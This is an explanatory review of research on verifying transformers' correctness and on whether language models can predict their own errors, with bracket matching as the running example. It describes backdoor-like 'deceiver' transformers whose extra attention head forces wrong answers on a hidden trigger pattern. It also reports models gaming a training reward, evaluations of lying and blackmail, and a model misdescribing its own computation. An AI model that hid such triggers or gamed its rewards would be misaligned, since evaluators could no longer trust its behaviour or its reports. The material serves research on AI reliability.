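Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, give explicit formulas. They compare a trained model with another transformer that computes the right answers. A machine that never returns to a state it has left can track whether the two have disagreed so far. If its longest chain of states has C steps, any disagreement must already occur on some string of at most C symbols. One of their two upper limits on C is

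(rL + s)! / ((rL)! · s!),

where L is the trained model's number of layers, s is the number of different symbols and r depends on the arithmetic. If rL is 1,000, the formula gives about 500,000 for 2 symbols and 10^86 for 50. A language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. The other limit grows exponentially with the size of each attention head.

They also proved a version for models that are mostly right. If a model errs on at most a share ε of random strings up to length K, where K is somewhat more than s times C, then it errs on a share of less than 3ε of random strings up to any greater length. Nearly every run has reached a state it cannot leave by length K, so further symbols rarely change anything. For training strings only slightly longer than C, the number of strings required is of order s^C, and Henry and colleagues found that lengthening the strings can be exponentially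 more efficient than adding more of them.

### Checking a finished model

A developer can also ask whether a finished model ever makes a particular kind of mistake. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) reduces such questions to whether a transformer accepts at least one input. For example, to confirm that a model never accepts a file in which a key lacks its value, the developer looks for an input that contains such a key and that the model accepts. Other work studies whether two models are equivalent, meaning that they give the same answer on every input. A developer could ask this about a trained model and a hand-built checker for depth 4.

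| Model | Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging hard attention with position vectors, even at logarithmic precision | Does it accept any input? | undecidable |
| A very simple transformer without position vectors or masking | Does it accept any input? | undecidable |
| Fixed precision, any position vectors | Does it accept any input? | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Fixed precision, repeating position vectors | Does it accept any input? | in NEXPTIME |
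| Hard attention | Does it accept any input? Is it equivalent to another model? | EXPSPACE-complete |
| C-RASP programs without subtraction | Does it accept any input? | NP-complete |

"Undecidable" means that no algorithm answers the question for every model. A computer can verify a proposed solution in polynomial time for problems in NP, and in exponential time for problems in NEXPTIME. Problems in EXPSPACE can be solved with exponential memory. A NEXPTIME-hard or EXPSPACE-complete problem provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

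Sälzer and colleagues proved their undecidability results with tilings. Their transformer reads its input as rows of square tiles and accepts if all neighbouring tiles match. No algorithm can decide for every set of tiles whether a matching arrangement exists. Sälzer and Köcher (2025) proved the result for the simpler model in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, using Hilbert's tenth problem.

Hard attention makes the question decidable, but the shortest relevant input can be extremely long. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) built a transformer that accepts only a complete record of a binary counter with 2^n digits, running from all zeros to all ones. Each row of the input contains one value of the counter, and the attention heads compare each digit with the one in the same column of the previous row. The transformer's size grows only polynomially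 with n, but the shortest input it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 6, that minimum is about 1.8 × 10^19.

A developer is unlikely to encounter such a model by accident. The hardness proof relies on transformers that encode huge counters, and Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformer that cannot encode them and would be easier to check. They also say that tools for verifying simpler feed-forward networks have improved substantially, while verifying transformers remains largely infeasible.

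### Certifying a model from its answers

A developer without access to a model's weights has only test results. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) asked how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a model is correct on all inputs of a given length. The examples have to rule out every incorrect model of the same architecture.

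Their proof starts from a correct transformer and adds one attention head, plus six entries in each internal vector. The extra head checks t chosen input bits for one particular pattern. When the pattern appears, the head forces a fixed answer that is wrong for at least half of the inputs with that pattern. Each of the 2^t possible patterns gives a different "deceiver", which is wrong only on inputs with that pattern. A single example can expose at most one deceiver, so certification takes at least 2^t examples, which is more than a billion when t is 30.

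The result applies to every function the original architecture can compute, including some that could be certified with a modest number of examples if the extra head were not available. The number of examples required remains exponential even if a polynomial number of errors is allowed. It becomes polynomial if errors are allowed on a fixed share of strings, but 1% of all 50-bit strings is about 11 trillion.

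Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also looked for errors that training produces without any deliberate trigger. They trained 150 transformers at each of three lengths to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. During training, the models also received the correct sums and carries. The models had to pass a training check and a validation check without an error. Each check covered up to 20,000 pairs of numbers and included, for every pair, the correct sum and each version of it with one bit flipped. The models then took the same kind of test on the held-out quarter of all pairs.

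| Bits per number | Models with errors on the held-out test, out of 150 | Median number of errors in those models |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 15.5 |

At 10 bits, the held-out test contained about 3.1 million examples, and no two of the ten faulty models shared an error. Ten well-chosen examples would expose all ten models, but a tester who picked examples at random would need 3,010,601, or about 96% of the test, for a 95% chance of exposing them all.

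Most users could tolerate five errors in three million. The experiment matters for anyone who needs proof of correctness, because a long record of perfect scores did not prove that the models were correct. Targeted tests did better than random ones. Checking only the correct sums and those with one of the three highest bits flipped cut the 10-bit test by two-thirds and still included 90% of the inputs on which any model erred.

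### Learning to detect errors from examples

All these results assume a source of right answers, such as a parser for brackets. For many other tasks, nobody can write down the full rule, so an error detector would have to learn it from examples. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible. The detector is given a list of candidate languages, one of which contains exactly the correct statements. It receives correct statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any particular statement. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always determines correctly whether the model ever produces an incorrect statement.

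A detector given only correct examples can provably learn whether a model's output contains errors exactly when a learner could identify the true language from the same examples. Once the detector has identified the language, it can compare more and more of the model's output with it. Conversely, a learner can identify the language by treating each candidate language as a model's output and using the detector to check it for errors. This rules out candidates that contain strings outside the true language, and the examples rule out those that are missing some of its strings.

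A learner can rarely identify a language from correct examples. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) summarises a classic result by the computer scientist E. Mark Gold, that this is impossible for essentially any interesting collection of languages that includes an infinite one.

Suppose that either all properly nested strings of brackets are correct, or only those up to some unknown depth are, and that the model writes properly nested strings of every depth. The model then makes errors only if there is a depth limit. An adversary shows the detector strings of depth 1 until it reports errors, which it must eventually do because the limit might be 1. The adversary then adds strings of depth 2 until the detector reports errors again, then depth 3, and so on. If this continues forever, the adversary eventually shows every properly nested string, so there is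 no limit and the model makes no errors. But the detector reports errors infinitely often, so it never settles on the right verdict.

Examples of wrong statements, labelled as wrong, remove the obstacle. If the detector goes through a list of every possible statement, each labelled right or wrong, it can report an error once it reaches a wrong statement that the model would produce. Any such statement appears on the list eventually, so this works for every collection of languages. Karbasi and colleagues take this result as theoretical support for training with human feedback. But the guarantee holds only in the limit. Until the detector finds an error, it reports that there are none, and it has no way to determine whether it has seen enough examples.

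### What a developer can still establish

A limit on input length makes checking possible for any transformer. Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is then decidable. For the more expressive classes they studied, it is NP-complete if the effort is measured against the length itself. A developer can test every short input. With two bracket types, there are about a billion strings of 15 symbols, which is few enough to test on a small model, but about 10^24 strings of 40 symbols, which is too many.

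Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, calculated the point of failure for small transformers designed so that their computations can be extracted as Python code. One model had to label each value in a list with the number of times it occurred. It scored 100% on a sample of test lists but failed on a list of seven 4s. It counted seven correctly but answered six, because no training example had required the answer seven. After Lee and colleagues added training examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were right on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven values.

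Their best bracket models labelled every position correctly in 98.6% of sampled Dyck-1 strings and 96.5% of Dyck-2 strings, but a verification program found errors in both models at the 15-bracket length used in training. Verification was also slow. On a related counting task, the program took about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and had not finished after eight hours for length eight, so the researchers ran the model on every input of that length instead.

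Testing can also still give a statistical estimate of a model's error rate. If a model makes no errors on 3,000 randomly chosen files, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its error rate on such files is below 0.1%. The estimate holds only for files drawn in the same way, and can't be extended to longer ones unless something like Henry and colleagues' theorem applies.

A developer can extend such estimates to other lengths by measuring accuracy at several lengths and fitting a curve, as Laber and colleagues did for brackets. The developer could then use the curve to choose the length beyond which the model should abstain. But the result depends on the shape assumed for the curve. Laber and colleagues' two estimates of the decay length for their largest model differed more than tenfold, so it would be better to base the cut-off on accuracy measured directly at nearby lengths.

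## The case that models know something of their own competence

A developer who has inputs with known answers can measure a model's accuracy at each length, but a programmer with one broken file has only the model and its output. Any signal in the model that rises and falls with the model's chance of being right would help the programmer. Researchers have found several such signals, and some separate right answers from wrong ones far better than chance. Most of the tests used facts, science or mathematics, so they provide only indirect evidence about nested strings.

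### Judging an answer already given

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question again with its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They used the probability the model gave to (A) as a measure of its confidence in the answer. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, short Python programs and the missing last word of a passage.

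Answers that the largest model gave more than a 50% chance of being right were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. With only a general prompt, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples of the same kind of task mostly corrected the calibration. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own answers before it rated one of them, which helped a lot on short answers but less on programs and worked mathematics. Models of every size were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models.

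### Predicting success from the question alone

To decline a task before attempting it, a model needs to estimate its chance of success without relying on an answer. Kadavath and colleagues had each model answer every training question 30 times. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict how often the model would answer correctly. This output uses the model's internal state at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything.

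The table gives the AUROC for the largest model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The middle column shows results after training on trivia questions only, and the last column shows results after training on the first four tasks, so the word problems were new to the model in both cases.

| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
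| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

The predictions carried over to unfamiliar tasks, but on three of the four they were much weaker than on trivia. Calibration suffered more, with the model trained on trivia mostly underestimating its success elsewhere and giving uniformly low estimates on the missing-word task. Training on four tasks made it overestimate its success on the word problems. A user could correct for these errors by moving the cut-off, but that requires test results, which a user with a new kind of task doesn't have.

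The estimates also changed when the prompt included relevant information, although training had used only questions without added context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model estimated an 18% chance of answering correctly. The estimate rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame preceded the question.

A model could do all this by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of the same design, A and B, trained on different text. A's estimates averaged 46% on trivia questions that only A got right and 41% on those that only B got right. B's averaged 41% on the first set and 48% on the second. Each model's estimates therefore contained some information specific to that model, but not much. That information matters for brackets, because matching them is trivial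 for a parser and general difficulty is a poor guide to where a given model fails.

This evidence comes from inside the models. Because the training adjusted the whole model along with the extra output, the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own success, but not how much of the signal was there beforehand.

### Choosing whether to answer

In *Search2Skill*, Ye, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave science questions to four Qwen3 models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. The models could answer directly or seek outside help first. They sought help 27 to 36 percentage points more often on questions they went on to get wrong than on those they got right. As a predictor of failure, seeking help therefore has an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68.

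The gap may reflect more than foresight, because what a model finds can change its final answer. But the models could sometimes identify the capability they lacked. When a model sought help and still failed, Ye and colleagues compared its description of the missing capability with a diagnosis from a stronger model that had the correct solution. They estimate that supplying the capabilities both models identified would raise accuracy by about 14 points on average.

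*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, a research report on the forum GreaterWrong, describes a game in which a model can answer a question or delegate it to a teammate. The model first sees how well the teammate has done. A separate test establishes which questions the model gets right by itself. The score is the correlation between the model's choice to answer and its success in that test, so a score of 1 means the model delegates exactly the questions it got wrong in that test.

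Most of the models scored significantly above zero on both factual and reasoning questions, but the highest score was 0.32. Some of that may come from surface cues such as question length, though a clear relationship remained in many of the models after statistically controlling for several such cues. Models tended to delegate too little on reasoning questions, especially when they had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. One explanation the report offers is that factual questions often contain unfamiliar names, which signal to the model that it doesn't know the answer.

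### Stated confidence and difficulty

The simplest way to get an estimate is to ask the model for a number. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) did this with eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Confidence rose with accuracy, but by less, so the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists find the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect.

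One set of questions varied only in difficulty. The model received a person's sex and current age, guessed the age at death, and stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US life tables. The model's average confidence was 34% for a margin of 1 year, where the real probability was 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, where the real probability was 92%.

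Stated confidence tracked real probability much more closely in the five models sold as reasoning models than in the other six, with average correlations of 0.94 and 0.48. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence grew with difficulty. A model scores about 0 if its confidence falls as much as it should when difficulty rises, and about 1 if it states the same confidence whatever the difficulty. The reasoning models averaged 0.17 and the others 0.73. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so its confidence hardly changed with difficulty.

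Memorised life tables may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it. Three of the reasoning models showed strong signs of using specific figures from the tables in half or more of their answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 almost never did, yet they still scored 0.18 and 0.33, well below five of the six other models.

Other self-ratings may also be more informative than confidence. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had twelve models attempt 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, ability and the effort it took. Effort and ability usually predicted failure better than confidence did. On the harder tasks, each model's best scale beat confidence by an average of 7 AUROC points for commercial models and 9 for open ones. These gains are somewhat inflated because confidence is one of the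 seven scales, so the best scale can never do worse than confidence. Effort ratings were also less optimistic than confidence ratings.

The effort scale was the better predictor on tasks that need a lot of reasoning, while the ability and confidence scales were better on tasks that mainly need recall. This suggests that a single confidence figure, tested on factual questions, may be a poor guide to how well the same model can judge its own work when following a procedure.

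### Unstable answers and long solutions

Some signals require no self-report. For example, a user can reword a problem several times and see whether the answer changes. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared ten signals, including this kind. It defined a problem's difficulty as the share of other models that got it wrong. The table gives the average rank correlation between four of the signals and difficulty on two sets of competition mathematics problems. A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

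| Signal | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between answers to seven rewordings | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Variety of answers to the same wording | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.26 | 0.24 |

The first signal also rose with difficulty in tests of reading, logical deduction and general knowledge, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.48. It reflects difficulty even when the model answers correctly. In one example, Qwen3-8B solved a complex-number problem that three-quarters of the other models failed to solve. But across seven rewordings, it gave the right answer twice, the same wrong answer three times and no usable answer twice.

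This measures difficulty for other models, so it is only indirect evidence that a model can anticipate its own errors. The signals were also weakest on problems the model had missed, where a warning matters most. The correlation for disagreement between rewordings averaged 0.49 on problems the model had solved and 0.18 on those it had missed.

Rewording a question to see whether the model's answer changes could be adapted to brackets. Swapping round and square brackets throughout a string doesn't change the correct verdict, so a model that changes its verdict must be wrong one of the two times. Giving the same verdict twice is weaker evidence, because a model that always answers "correct" would do that too. Solution length is a riskier signal. Bao and colleagues found longer solutions on harder problems, but the models that Petty and colleagues tested on grammars wrote less once the strings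 grew beyond a certain length, so a short answer there could mean that the model had stopped working through the problem.

### Training models to assess themselves

Two recent methods try to strengthen these signals through training. In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) had a model generate tasks that it labelled feasible or infeasible for itself. The model then classified each task eight times, and training rewarded it according to the share of classifications that agreed with the majority, without using outside labels. Models had begun to exploit tasks that made agreement too easy, such as requests for images, so Kale and Dhami filtered these out.

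After 30 rounds, the consistency of the models' judgements about their own tasks rose from 33.6% to 43.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39.2% to 48.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The 28% gain Kale and Dhami report for Llama is relative to its low starting point. On a separate set of answerable and unanswerable questions, the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that are justified with the share of cases caught, rose from 56.1 to 63.1 for Llama and from 62.2 to 68.3 for Qwen.

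Neither test had the models attempt the tasks they had judged. A model that answered eight times out of eight that it could check a string of 10,000 brackets would earn the full reward even if it always failed at the task. The results show that training can make a model's judgments of its abilities more stable and make the model somewhat better at spotting unanswerable questions.

In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick the more trustworthy of two solutions to the same mathematical problem, using about 70,000 comparisons labelled by a larger model. They then gave it ordinary training on mathematics. A model with 14 billion parameters averaged 69.4% on mathematics after both stages, against 67.2% without the comparisons. Its F1 score for abstaining on questions with no proper answer rose from 60.8 to 66.4.

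The trained model still abstained on only about half of the questions that called for it, although more than nine in ten of its abstentions were justified. At 4 billion parameters, the model trained on comparisons scored 64.5 for abstention, lower than the 67.0 scored by a model trained on about 80,000 solved problems instead. Li and colleagues also taught the larger model to abstain by example. This raised its abstention score more than the comparisons had, but its accuracy on answerable questions was 8.5 points lower.

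The abstention test used questions that were unanswerable or left out necessary information. A question about a long bracket string has a definite answer and includes all the necessary information, so a model that had learned only to detect missing information would have no basis for abstaining. Learning to recognise flawed reasoning could help more, if the model writes out enough steps for the flaw to appear.

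### Familiar names and long procedures

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) cites work that identified circuits, or groups of connected components, that help models distinguish entities they know from those they don't. Such a circuit can give a useful warning before the model answers, because training text that mentions a name often enough to make it familiar probably also taught the model facts about the person. Familiarity can still mislead when the model knows of the person but not the fact in question.

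A long bracket string contains the same few familiar symbols as a short one, and the model may be able to recite the rule for checking it. Whether the check succeeds depends on how many steps it takes and how often the model makes a mistake. To forecast this, the model can read the string's length from the input, but it has to learn its error rate from experience of its own results. Lindsey also notes that models can misdescribe how they carry out calculations, so being able to state the textbook procedure doesn't guarantee that a model can correctly describe how it performs it.

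The kind of training Kadavath and colleagues used does supply that experience, because the labels record the model's own successes and failures. Their arithmetic results are the most encouraging for brackets. The problems ranged from 4 + 9 to 622 × 363 − 596, so the number of digits and operations probably gave the model a good indication of its chances. The same training on bracket strings of many lengths might teach a model to decline the long ones. The flipping argument doesn't rule this out, since an estimate for all strings of a given length doesn't identify which ones the model gets wrong. But the estimate could fail on strings longer than those in training, just as the trivia-trained estimates weakened on new tasks.

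Most of the remaining evidence on procedures comes from mathematics, code and logic, and the clearest evidence that a signal is specific to one model comes from trivia. None of this work measures how predicted and actual accuracy change as a bracket string grows longer or deeper. Michael and colleagues provide the closest comparison between recall and a multi-step task, using science questions and logic puzzles from the US law school admission test. The table shows results for five of their models, in percent.

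| Model | Science: confidence | Science: right | Puzzles: confidence | Puzzles: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 84 | 94 | 67 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 92 | 97 | 86 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92 | 97 | 71 | 45 |
| o3 | 83 | 98 | 82 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 95 |

The first three models lowered their confidence on the puzzles, so their confidence partly reflected how much harder the task was for them. But it fell by about 20 points at most, while their accuracy fell by more than 50. A confidence cut-off chosen on the science questions would probably let through many of their wrong answers to the puzzles.

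## The case that models' reports about themselves are not self-knowledge

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a deeply nested file, and the model replies that it is unreliable at deep nesting. The reply may reflect the kind of internal signal that Kadavath and colleagues found. But forum threads, papers and instruction pages have described language models' trouble with brackets for years, and a model trained on that text could give the same reply without any information about itself.

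Many tests of self-awareness can't distinguish self-knowledge from general knowledge about chatbots. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 15 cognitive functions. Nearly all the models beat chance, though most fell well short of people in metacognition (judging one's own thinking) and self-awareness. But any model that knows what a chatbot is can answer one of the items, in which it chooses whether thoughtful replies or charm, wit and beauty would be the more workable way for it to persuade someone.

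### Taking the self out of the question

A model with self-knowledge should predict its own behaviour better than a general description of AI does. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this on six small and mid-sized models and on three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with reasoning on and off. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving way to pushback, gaming a scoring system, misuse under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking an airline's rules, handing customers to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail.

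Each evaluation measures a model's rate of some behavior under many conditions. In the pushback test, the conditions are academic subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a right answer when the user insists on a wrong one. The models predicted these rates, and Blandfort and Pawar correlated the predictions with the measurements. They then asked the models the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and also tried predicting each model's rates from what the other models wrote about themselves.

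| Evaluations | What the model received | Answers about itself | Answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | a description | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| All nine | the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Factual accuracy only | a description | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Factual accuracy only | the exact test questions | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

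Seeing the exact questions helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The last column benefits from averaging several models' answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. But averaging doesn't explain why each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, a difference of only 0.02.

A record of the model's own past results helped too, raising the correlation to 0.19. But when Blandfort and Pawar gave the same record to a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, the correlation reached 0.28. The useful information was in the record, and another model could use it at least as well.

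Naming the model did consistently make the answers more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models given only a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general. On factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rate as higher. A model may therefore accept that AI systems make mistakes with brackets and still expect to do better itself.

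The leading models' reports about themselves were no more accurate than those of the smaller models, although the margin of error allows for a modest improvement. In a small exception to the overall result, answers based on the exact questions carried some information that the other models' measured behaviour did not (a correlation of 0.12 after accounting for that behaviour). Blandfort and Pawar point out that this could come from reading the questions well, without any self-knowledge.

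The test is weakest on factual accuracy, the evaluation closest to bracket matching. Largely the same subjects are hard for different models, so only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, compared with about 97% on the airline tasks. Even a model with perfect self-knowledge could hardly have shown it on factual accuracy.

### Looking inside the model

Models might have private information that their written answers leave out. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for it in the internal states of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's state after reading the question or another model's state after reading it.

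On the full sets of questions, the other model's state usually worked about as well as the model's own. This could be because the models find the same questions hard, since any two of them were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a model's own state gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for mathematical ones.

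This agrees with the small model-specific signal that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia. It is discouraging for self-knowledge about brackets, because checking brackets is a procedure, like much of mathematics, and relies little on recalling facts.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on claims about how each would respond if a prompt changed. Each model learned to predict the other as well as it predicted itself. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a model can learn to explain its own internal workings better than another model can explain them, and Ashuach and colleagues cite experiments that support it.

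### Learning to track consistency

Training models on their own successes and failures looked like the most promising way to get them to warn about long bracket strings. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches. They trained ten open-weight models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, without written reasoning. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics differed from the training topics.

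Yax and colleagues define accuracy as the probability a model gives to the right option. They define consistency as

1 − H / log M,

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 1 when one option gets all the probability and 0 when all options get the same. It takes no account of which option is right:

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
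|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |

Training raised the correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.04 to 0.73, although part of the gain may come from reading confidence off an added output instead of asking for a number. On science and medicine questions, however, the models' confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model often gave high confidence to questions on which it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the chance rate, even though its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

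On arithmetic, by contrast, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test problems were easy multiplications, and training had included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions, so the model had seen its results on very similar problems. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science or medicine, the models' confidence again tracked consistency. Across all the data, confidence tracked accuracy less and consistency more as questions became less similar to those in training.

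Consistency is a property of the model itself, so a model that tracks its own consistency is doing more than repeating text about AI. But a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. The models learned about their accuracy more as an outsider would, from a record of results on similar questions.

These models were small and answered only factual questions and short calculations, so the results may not apply to large models that write out their steps. If they do apply, a model trained on its results for strings of 10 to 300 brackets might predict its accuracy well at 150 brackets, but at 3,000 it would probably rely on consistency instead.

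### Errors that repeat

Inconsistent answers are a good warning of random slips. If a model loses track of the stack at a different place on each attempt and then guesses, its answers vary. Checking consistency does not reveal a systematic fault, however. A model that counts each bracket type separately accepts `([)]` every time. It also accepts `[(])`, so the check suggested earlier, swapping the bracket types, would not expose the fault either.

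Models do fail systematically. In Rai and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 XL failed on all 150 prompts that needed three closing parentheses. The larger models that Laber and colleagues tested may have had a similar problem on long strings, where their accuracy levelled off near 50%. About half of the strings were correctly nested, so a model could score about 50% by guessing at random or by always answering "correct". The accuracy figures can't distinguish random guessing, which would give a useful warning through low consistency, from always answering "correct", which would be perfectly consistent and give no warning.

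### Predicting success on coding tasks

Coding tasks are closer to the programmer's situation than multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks before attempting it. They turned hidden reasoning off so that a model couldn't solve the task before giving its estimate.

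Every model overestimated its success rate, but most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where these predictions seemed to improve and overconfidence fell. The experiment had no control like Blandfort and Pawar's question about AI agents in general, so the predictions may only reflect which tasks are hard for any model.

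Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. A model with perfect foresight would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the prompt.

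GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. It had started using its existing ability to tell good contracts from bad ones to turn some down, though that ability had not improved. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience.

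All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, despite a record of failing about half the contracts they could have taken. Anyone reading that record could have made a better estimate by counting. The models' decisions were reasonable given their estimates, so the losses came mainly from the estimates.

In the last experiment, ten models worked on 499 software-repair tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the model estimated its chance of solving the task. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Instead, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Only four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination (how well their estimates separated successes from failures) after submission than after the first step.

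The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence then rose slowly on tasks they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. It recovered in several of these models when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the submitted answer. Most of the OpenAI models improved during the tasks, but models with reasoning did no better than models without it.

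Halfway through a long bracket repair, a model's confidence may therefore partly reflect how much work it has already done. The tested models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, are no longer the leading ones, so the size of this bias may have changed.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at three levels of reasoning effort. On questions the models got wrong at all three levels, going from low to high effort raised the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Accuracy on these questions was zero, so the whole increase came from greater confidence in wrong answers.

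On graduate-level science questions, by contrast, more reasoning made the models more accurate and better calibrated. This helps reconcile the result with Michael and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' stated confidence follows difficulty more closely. A model can become better calibrated on average while also becoming more confident in its wrong answers.

One likely cause of overconfidence is that the model reads its own reasoning before it states its confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this in a small experiment with a model that handles images and text. The model reasoned and answered several times, with its earlier attempts still in view. After one round, it gave its answer a probability close to 1, although its accuracy had not improved.

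A written stack could have the same effect. If a model records a square bracket where the string has a round one, every later line builds on the mistake, and the final answer is consistent with everything above it. To find the error, the model has to compare the wrong line with the input. When Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

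Expressions of doubt in a model's reasoning do not reliably warn of a wrong answer either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 reasoning texts from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them express uncertainty more often, but that this often had no relation to whether the answer was right. Well-calibrated confidence was one of the best signs of a right answer, so a remark such as "I may be wrong here" is less informative than a tested confidence estimate.

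### Describing a method the model did not use

A model's account of how it works can also come from text about how people work. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out steps. One set of internal components estimates the sum's rough size while another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the units and carrying the 1.

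Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model's explanation is a separate computation that starts from the answer already given. This computation is not guaranteed to use the information that produced the answer.

The same could happen with brackets. Textbooks explain bracket matching with a stack, so a model will probably describe a stack whatever it does internally. Wen and colleagues found that small transformers can predict brackets accurately with attention patterns that look nothing like a stack. A model that described a stack but counted each bracket type separately would falsely reassure the user that it handles strings such as `([)]` correctly.

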